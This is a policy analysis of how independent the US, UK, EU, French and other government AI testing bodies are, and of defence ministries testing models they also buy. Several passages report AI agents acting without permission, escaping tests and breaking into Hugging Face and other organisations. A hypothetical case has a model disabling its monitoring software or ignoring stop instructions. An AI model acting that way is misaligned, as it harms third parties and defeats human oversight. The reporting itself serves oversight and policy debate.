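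The centre does better than the NSA on separation because it doesn't use frontier models for military or intelligence work. But it does have some involvement in government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, when the government buys AI. Testing for a buyer needn't compromise the tester, provided the buyer can't change the result.

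Being housed in a civilian department did little to protect the centre from the White House. The Commerce Department is part of the same executive branch as the officials who wanted CAISI to be quiet, and Lutnick had reportedly invited two of the President's advisers to help run the centre. H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would have prevented the June halt only if it also required the centre to publish. Even then, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress might not be able to protect the director from dismissal while the centre remains in the executive branch.

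One practical benefit of CAISI's civilian status was that it could publish by default until someone stopped it. Because it had published before, Congress noticed when the reports stopped. Analysts told the *Journal* that this openness was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The NSA has never published comparable assessments of frontier models, so if its superiors suppressed one, outsiders would see no break in publication.

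## How independent is the UK's AI Security Institute?

AISI kept publishing its test results in 2026 after its American counterpart stopped, and it had several times the money and staff. But it has no better legal protection. No statute creates AISI, defines its task or protects its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The web page that carries their letter to the Prime Minister describes AISI as "a research organisation within" a government department.

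### A unit inside a department

Soon after the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, told technology executives about a forthcoming AI bill. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the bill would have made AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The government has not introduced the bill, so Andy Burnham was able to transfer AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 as part of a reorganisation of departments. A later prime minister could move AISI again, merge it with a policy team or close it without Parliament having to repeal an Act.

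The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister, but also to the officials who promote AI. The Cabinet Office says a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will drive strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new department for business and science.

Jade Leung's work covered both parts of the dual mandate. Until the end of September 2026, she was AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back for personal reasons, Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. According to the Cabinet Office, she then became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Someone who has run the tests can explain them to a prime minister better than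 most advisers can, but she was also helping to attract the industry whose models her colleagues were testing.

The same ministers fund AISI. The autumn Budget of 2026 added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street gave no figure for AISI's share, so ministers can still decide how much of the new money goes to testing.

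### The mandate before and after February 2025

National security was part of the institute's job from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It argued that government should do them because companies' own safety research had no common standard and because only governments had the sensitive knowledge that national security tests required. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to its own *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

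The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and made security and crime its priorities. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team studies the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, among other subjects, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

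Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and this was partly true. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* points out that crime and security were already in the remit. Kyle also told Parliament, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so research on loss of control continued.

The government dropped bias and free speech from the institute's remit when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who welcomed the work on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the new scope excluded bias in AI applications. Ministers can reasonably set a tester's priorities, and nobody has shown that the change altered a finding, but it shows that a minister can remove a whole class of harm from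 AISI's work by announcement. The press release about the change also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the government was seeking a commercial partnership with a company whose models its institute tested.

### What the security agencies can do

AISI had links with the security agencies before it took its present name. The advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. Officials this senior could tell the testers which threats most worried the agencies. The board also included academic researchers, and the officials' role was to advise on the work, not to approve results.

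AISI works most closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. ADS, the trade body for the defence and aerospace industries, says in *UK AI Security Institute established* that AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in October 2026 Narayan gave AISI, the NCSC and the culture department a further joint task of developing ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. This should let AISI's testers learn from real incidents, but it could also put them in an awkward position if an agent they had tested and found manageable later caused one.

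Of AISI's partners, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the closest to a military user, because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* reads the partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security, and warns that such models have cyber vulnerabilities. The partnership lets AISI and Dstl use each other's methods and expertise, but it gives AISI no legal power to inspect the armed forces' own AI, which comes under the ministry's rules.

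None of these announcements gives GCHQ, the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence a veto over AISI's findings, but the agencies do have some indirect influence. If the NCSC shares a secret technique with AISI for a test, it can insist that AISI keep the result secret too. AISI can avoid this condition in most of its cyber work by designing tests from public material, but not when a test depends on secret knowledge.

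### Unwelcome results

AISI's published evaluations are better evidence of its independence than its place in government. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found the model substantially more capable in cyber offence than any it had tested before. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the then technology secretary said other governments had asked to learn from the work.

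The evaluation of GPT-5.5 then showed that OpenAI had a model of similar strength, which did slightly better than Mythos on expert tasks. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* had reported that a model first completed an expert cyber task only that year.

The developers had some reason to welcome these results. A company that sells its models to cyber defenders can advertise a high score, and Anthropic had itself restricted access to Mythos on security grounds.

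AI companies can less easily advertise with reports that their models acted without permission than with reports of what their models can do. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions that AISI published an account during the summer of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5. AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks was at least as awkward for OpenAI. The tests on GPT-5.5 had measured whether the model could complete an attack set by the testers, but Astra attacked without being asked. Customers could also read that the newer product had behaved less reliably than older ones.

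This record is stronger than CAISI's, whose best-known reports found that Chinese models trailed American ones. But AISI's findings all concerned foreign companies, and none embarrassed a British minister. Its independence would face a harder test if it had to report that a model already used across the civil service was unsafe, particularly now that AISI shares a department with the officials in charge of that use.

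### The loss of access in autumn 2026

AISI had unusually good access to frontier models until the summer. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations given both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the American export restrictions had shut foreign users out of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

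Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

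De Zoete explained AISI's position in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

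That defence is fair for capability. If two companies' models are about equally good at hacking, the government can test one to learn roughly what the other can do. The defence is weaker for safeguards and behaviour, which depend on how each company trained its model, so a test of Astra can't show whether Mythos 5.1 follows instructions.

The problem spread to more models on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Mint adds that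 the White House wanted time to secure American systems first.

Politico's account relies on two anonymous sources, and neither company confirmed it to ITPro. The official's description is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra only weeks before. American testers may have finished testing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

A government understandably wants to repair its own networks before a foreign agency receives a tool that could break into them. But the delay hampered AISI's testing. AISI can buy access once a model is on sale, but an ordinary account has the safeguards switched on, and the developer can no longer fix problems before release. The White House office that reportedly made the request is headed by Sean Cairncross, who reportedly also helped to stop CAISI's publications. If both accounts are right, the same office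 restricted the American institute's publishing and the British institute's testing.

British ministers then lobbied for access to be restored. Narayan said they had worked with the US government and the companies at a gathering held by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the White House had changed its mind. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

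Gemini is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. His statement therefore does not establish whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. He also said that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" because it relied on other people's technology.

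### Could AISI afford to offend anyone?

The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI as punishment for its criticism of Mythos 5, which AISI had published shortly before. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, and Politico's sources traced the later request to the White House.

AISI did not visibly soften its reports to win back access. The best single piece of evidence for its independence in practice is that it published the Astra result on 28 September, less than a week after OpenAI launched models that AISI reportedly could not access.

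AISI still has an incentive to be tactful, because both the companies and the American government have now seen that they can withhold a model without breaking any rule. Testers who want access to the next model may soften a headline or leave out a doubtful result, and nobody outside would notice. More money would not remove this pressure, since AISI's budget was already far larger than CAISI's.

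### Testing without powers

MPs and peers have repeatedly asked whether AISI needs legal authority. In July 2025 the technology minister Feryal Clark was asked about statutory powers and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A second minister gave a similar answer in October to a peer who asked about binding regulatory functions for AISI. In May 2026 an MP told Narayan that voluntary commitments were insufficient for risks comparable to those of nuclear weapons. Narayan replied by pointing to the rules on the use of AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

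Regulation at the point of use works well when a known organisation applies a model to a known task. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, the financial regulator can investigate the bank. This approach works badly for dangers that arise before anyone has bought the model. During OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and British regulators had no bank, hospital or employer to question.

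Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised that incident with Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether companies had to report such incidents. Narayan's October speech partly answered these questions. He promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and said it would look at reports of serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

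Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found little commitment in these plans. She objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that they gave regulators no extra power, set no deadline and placed no duty on developers. She added that only the victims of an incident, such as a water company, might have to report it, and not the developer whose agent caused it.

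The bill was in the House of Lords in October. It covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. At the end of November, Downing Street promised to pass it with an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the rules. Neither the bill nor the amendment gives AISI a right to demand a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". oliritchie's blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that Labour should now keep that promise, because models have acquired the dangerous abilities that were hypothetical when Labour made it.

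A statutory right of access would help AISI more against a reluctant company than against the White House. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and the other leading Western developers are American. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model in the country. In September, however, that condition would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between British law and a request from their own government, and they might have delayed their British launch.

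Forcing developers to cooperate could also reduce their goodwill towards AISI. They currently let it switch off filters and talk to it daily, but a company that had to cooperate might hand over only what the law required. This is a reason to keep the voluntary agreements alongside a legal minimum that would let AISI insist on a test when a company refused.

### The seven tests applied to AISI

| Test | AISI's position in late 2026 |
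|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; the Prime Minister can move or close it |
| Security of the head's post | No statutory term or special protection from dismissal |
| Budget and staff | Well funded, but ministers decide how much it gets |
| Separation from buyers and users | Outside the defence and intelligence agencies; shares a department and a minister with those who promote and adopt AI |
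| Right of access | Voluntary agreements, which the US government can in effect suspend |
| Freedom to report | Publishes critical results regularly, with no legal right to do so |
| Power to trigger action | Can advise developers and ministers but can't require a response |

AISI has hardly more formal independence than the American centre. It is more independent in practice, mainly because British ministers have funded it and let it publish. Those are choices by the government of the day, so they protect AISI only while ministers find its work useful or at least harmless.

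Parliament has not been a strong substitute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chairman complained that AISI did not confirm a July request for a meeting until September, and then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. A small institute dealing with several crises may simply have been slow. But by government convention, civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their ministers, so AISI's directors have no separate standing to tell Parliament that a minister is wrong.

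The prospect of jobs in industry is another source of pressure. Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Her complaint concerned ARIA, but AISI's specialists have equally good prospects at the companies they test, and AISI has no statute that could impose a waiting period before they move.

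Political support can also distort a tester's work. Burnham has made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and he uses AISI's warnings to argue for an agreement. This gives AISI's officials a reason to make their warnings sound strong. AISI's directors did express doubt in the November letter, writing "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" before their conclusion that AI could outpace human control. Burnham read those words to MPs, The Straits Times reported. Publishing evidence that a risk was smaller than the Prime Minister had said would be a better sign of AISI's independence.

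## What do the EU, France and other countries do differently?

AISI has to persuade developers to cooperate, whereas the European Union can fine them if they refuse. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which uses it through its AI Office. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* explains that the Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office has no military or intelligence role.

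The EU's AI Office both regulates AI and promotes it. The European Commission lists an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI" among the Office's aims, and the Office has a unit for excellence in AI and robotics alongside its units for safety and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, is responsible both for enforcing the rules and for making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. This conflict between roles has mattered little so far because the companies under most scrutiny are American. It would matter more if the Office had to restrict a European developer such as Mistral AI.

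### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they build on one another. The Office starts by requiring a developer to hand over documents, such as technical descriptions and summaries of training data. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission's Scientific Panel raises an alert about a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

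The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum to a company that withholds information or access.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's source code and weights, as well as access to the computers that host it. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The developer may have to give them every level of access that its own employees have.

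The Commission can make a developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify them. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because the few organisations that know how to test frontier models often work for the developers.

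The Scientific Panel could also put pressure on the Office from outside. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. But the panel isn't fully separate from the Office. The Commission's list of members in November included Alessandro Abate, and by the time enforcement began, the AI Office had appointed him as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

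The implementing act also has a procedure for disputes over publication. The Commission must protect business secrets, but it can publish information that a company considers confidential if there is an overriding reason. It must give the company a week to object and must then explain its decision. Executive Order 14409 contains no comparable procedure for the NSA's findings.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must first provisionally find that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. This power is narrower than a licensing system, in which every developer would need permission, but it is closer to a power to block models than anything AISI, CAISSI or the NSA has.

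### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

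The main case so far concerns AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it found insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

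On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Developers must report serious incidents to the Office, and Virkkunen said they had. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

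Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the inquiry an investigation. It may not yet have been a formal one, since in November Virkkunen was still speaking of investigations as a possible next step. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The EU has therefore used its legal powers to produce a lot of correspondence but no published test of a frontier model. AISI, which has none of these powers, published several in the same year. But a few months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody during the first year.

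### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can take action over the escaped agents. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although "testing in real world conditions" remains covered. A Commission official said that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

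The official's interpretation has practical appeal because a developer shouldn't avoid responsibility for a real break-in by calling it a test. But the Act's wording makes it hard for the Commission to defend, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape doesn't put it there. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking live websites is operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attacks. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

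The dispute affects how early the Office can intervene. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and they must evaluate it before they sell it in Europe. The Office can therefore learn early that a model is coming and later ask for the developer's test results. Its right to test the model itself before release is much less certain.

### Access without an order

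In May 2026 the Commission still depended on developers giving it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman promising that the Commission would get access to Mythos, if it needed it, once its new powers began.

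By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, rather than the AI Office. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), a spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said that ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra earlier. The Commission seems to have negotiated this access. Techzine reports that it did not include Mythos 5.1, the newer version that AISI also lacked.

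A formal order might have failed anyway. The AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, so a developer that doesn't offer its model there can argue that the Commission has no right to inspect it. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations even after the United States lifted its export restrictions on 30 June.

The Commission also needs secure computers to run the models. Without them, a right to demand weights is of little use, because a leak would give attackers the model. The Commission is building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A platform for cybersecurity tests is due by the end of 2026, and the Commission expects a larger evaluation capacity to start work in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

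Staffing is another limit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 people before enforcement began, with just over 40 in its safety unit. In a study that Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The military exclusion

The European Commission has no authority over purely military systems. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, justifies it by the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy.

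The word "exclusively" greatly limits the exclusion, because a system that an army shares with a hospital isn't exclusively military. The exclusion also applies only "in so far" as the use is military, so the Act can cover one customer's use of a piece of software but not another's.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI "systems" but doesn't mention "models". The Act treats a model as a component from which companies build systems such as chatbots. Its exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release cover both, using the phrase "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties for the model even if an army is one of its customers. Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, reads the Act this way, although a vendor's reading carries little legal weight.

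A government could reply that Article 2(3) begins with a broader rule that the Act must not affect member states' powers over national security. The government could object on that ground if the AI Office asked a developer for records that would reveal how an army uses a model, even though the request concerned a model.

In practice, national security is also hard to tell apart from public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns. An intelligence service that uses a model to track a suspected terrorist is probably protecting national security, but a police force that uses the same model on the same suspect is probably doing law enforcement, which the Act covers.

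### One model, two customers

Suppose a French company sells the public a general-purpose model advanced enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties. The French army buys a copy, which the company trains on military reports and modifies so that it no longer refuses to discuss weapons. Officers then use it on a classified network to summarise intelligence and suggest targets.

| Version | Duties under the AI Act | Who checks |
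|---|---|---|
| Public model | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | AI Office |
| Army's system, in purely military use | None | Defence ministry, under national rules |
| Army's system, if the police start using it for criminal investigations | Rules for police use, with those for high-risk systems applying from December 2027 | AI Office or a national authority, depending on who built the system |

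Having a military customer doesn't exempt the company from its duties for the public model. But the only body sure to check the army's version is the ministry that bought it. From the AI Office's work on the public model, the army would learn, for example, how good the underlying model is at finding software flaws. It would learn little about how often the altered version suggests the wrong target, because the company has changed both the model's training and its safeguards.

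The AI Office might not hear about problems that the army found either. If officers discovered that the model sometimes disabled the software monitoring it, the Act would not oblige them to tell anyone outside the ministry, and they might never tell the company. If the company knew that the public model had the same flaw, it would have to deal with it, but secrecy rules could still stop the company from telling the Office how it had found out.

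EU law doesn't require member states to appoint an independent body to check the army's version of a model, but Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act doesn't prevent them from doing so. Whether a country has one therefore depends on its own rules.

### INESIA, between security and business

The SGDSN, the French prime minister's security secretariat, helps to run France's INESIA and sets its programme with the economy ministry's directorate-general for enterprise. Neither body is an independent regulator. The SGDSN is responsible for protecting the state, and the directorate-general is responsible for helping French businesses.

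The government did not create a new legal entity for INESIA. It brought together four existing bodies, which LNE (2025) lists:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a public research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government data-science unit that helps regulators examine digital platforms
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory

LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. INESIA therefore started with experienced testers, though most of their experience is with systems much simpler than today's frontier models.

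Some of INESIA's four members are closer to the SGDSN than others. ANSSI answers to it, so the SGDSN both helps to direct INESIA and controls one of its laboratories. A budget report by the French Sénat puts the secretariat's funds for 2026 at €318 million, an increase of €23 million, to pay for cybersecurity, defence against foreign digital interference and support for the intelligence services. Inria and LNE are public institutions with their own management and reputations. If the SGDSN kept a subject out of INESIA's programme, Inria's researchers could still study it and publish in their own names.

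INESIA has published its plan for 2026 and 2027, but there is no public sign that it tests frontier models before release. When The Decoder described in May Europe's difficulties with Mythos, AISI was the only European government body that had tested the model directly. INESIA also has no published mandate to inspect the models that the French armed forces use.

This makes it hard to judge how the SGDSN's involvement affects INESIA's independence. As far as outsiders know, the institute hasn't yet had an alarming result about a new model that the two bodies that oversee it might want to suppress. If it did, the SGDSN, whose other work depends on secrecy, would be involved in deciding whether to publish it.

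### Asia, Canada and Australia

Governments elsewhere have mostly chosen civilian hosts. The table gives the arrangements under which each country set up its institute.

| Country | Host | Start | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and coordination between ministries |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded research institute under the science ministry | 2024 | Evaluation, research and support for AI policy |
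| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | 2024 | Research on testing and safe design |
| Canada | Department for innovation and industry, with research through two outside bodies | 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Australia | Department of industry and science | 2026 | Testing, and advice to ministers and regulators |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry, working through a network of universities and other partners | 2025 | Safety research suited to Indian languages and conditions |

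Singapore's institute is formally the furthest from ministers because it belongs to a university. Its researchers can publish as academics do, but a university has no authority to require OpenAI to provide a model. The organisations that host the Japanese, Canadian and Australian institutes promote industry, so these institutes have a mild version of the AI Office's dual mandate.

South Korea has gone furthest towards giving its safety institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute and requires developers of the largest models to manage risks and report to the science minister. The minister enforces the law, drawing on the institute's expertise. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which would barely affect a large developer. Like the EU's law, the Korean one excludes AI that serves only national defence or security.

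Small institutes can gain some strength by working together. Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the EU, the United States and Britain. Christoph says the members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. A shared method makes it harder for one government to pressure its testers unnoticed, because foreign colleagues can repeat the test, though only if they also have the model.

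### Host, legal powers or access?

Neither AISI nor ENISA received Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic gave it to nobody outside the United States. AISI had an excellent relationship with Anthropic but no legal powers, while ENISA had the backing of the Commission, which has the power to fine. A foreign tester's access to the newest models depends first on the developer and its home government. A better statute in London or Brussels can't do much about that while the model is unavailable in Europe.

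The law makes more difference once a company wants to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer the AI Office's questions or face a fine, and the Office could follow up with harder questions in November without relying on the companies' goodwill. AISI has more reason to be careful with the same companies, since they can decline to send it their next model. Legal powers therefore protect a tester's independence from developers, if it also has the staff and computers to check their claims.

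Statutory powers do less to protect independence from the government. The EU AI Office's powers belong to the Commission, so a commissioner who wanted to avoid a trade dispute with the United States could leave them unused. Publishing by default, as AISI does, may protect independence better, because outsiders can see what the testers found and ask why if nobody acts on it.

Which part of government hosts a safety unit matters most for military systems. The European and Korean laws both exempt these systems from the civilian rules, so a civilian institute can examine an army's version of a model only if the army agrees. A unit inside the defence ministry might be able to examine it without outside permission, but it could report to the people who bought the model.

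## Can a ministry test models that it also buys and uses?

The US defence department is a large customer of the frontier developers, and one of its agencies, the NSA, helps decide which of their models the government should test.

### What the department buys

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the US defence department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Four months later it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. The four agreements allow up to $800 million in total, but actual spending could be much lower.

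The department soon used Anthropic's models to support American operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By September 2026 the department was making its first wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The NSA has reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview.

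### Four ways a purchase can distort a test

A ministry that has bought a model may be reluctant to find fault with it. Suppose an army has spent a year connecting a model to its classified networks, and a tester then discovers that the model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Reporting this would embarrass whoever chose the supplier and could leave units without a tool they rely on. The tester could soften the report without falsifying anything, by calling the fault minor or recommending further study.

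To check whether a ministry's testers are reluctant to fail models it has bought, testers with no stake in the contract could test the same models and see whether they find more serious faults. This would reveal more than a drop in failures after a purchase, which might suggest reluctance but might also mean that the ministry bought the good models. Another warning sign would be a lower pass mark after a purchased model had missed the old one.

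Pressure to approve a model quickly can shorten the test enough to miss faults, even if no commander asks anyone to conceal them. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of catching at least one, but a test of 300 has only a 26% chance. Evidence of this pressure would include test plans that shrink once a deployment date is set, frequent waivers, and units that start using a model before the testers have reported.

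A ministry may also want a capability because it is dangerous. A civilian tester who found that a model could break into a common industrial controller would want the developer to restrict the model and the manufacturer to repair the controller. An intelligence agency might want to use the break-in itself, which either remedy would prevent. This interest is real, since Anthropic's terms for the US defence department allowed offensive cyber operations. The best evidence of whether it distorts oversight would be records of when an agency discovered such abilities, when it told the companies, and how many cases it never disclosed. Those records would normally be secret, so outsiders would struggle to detect the distortion.

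Finally, a ministry can use a test result, or its control over access to government work, as leverage over a supplier. Losing other customers may hurt the supplier more than losing the government contract. A $200 million agreement is small for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. But Anthropic presented evidence that an adverse label from the department could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Leverage is a plausible explanation for an adverse finding that appears during a negotiation, is withdrawn when the supplier gives in, or applies to one supplier but not to competitors with the same fault.

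### The dispute over Claude

The department's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a defence ministry judging a frontier developer it also buys from, although the dispute concerned a legal designation rather than a test result.

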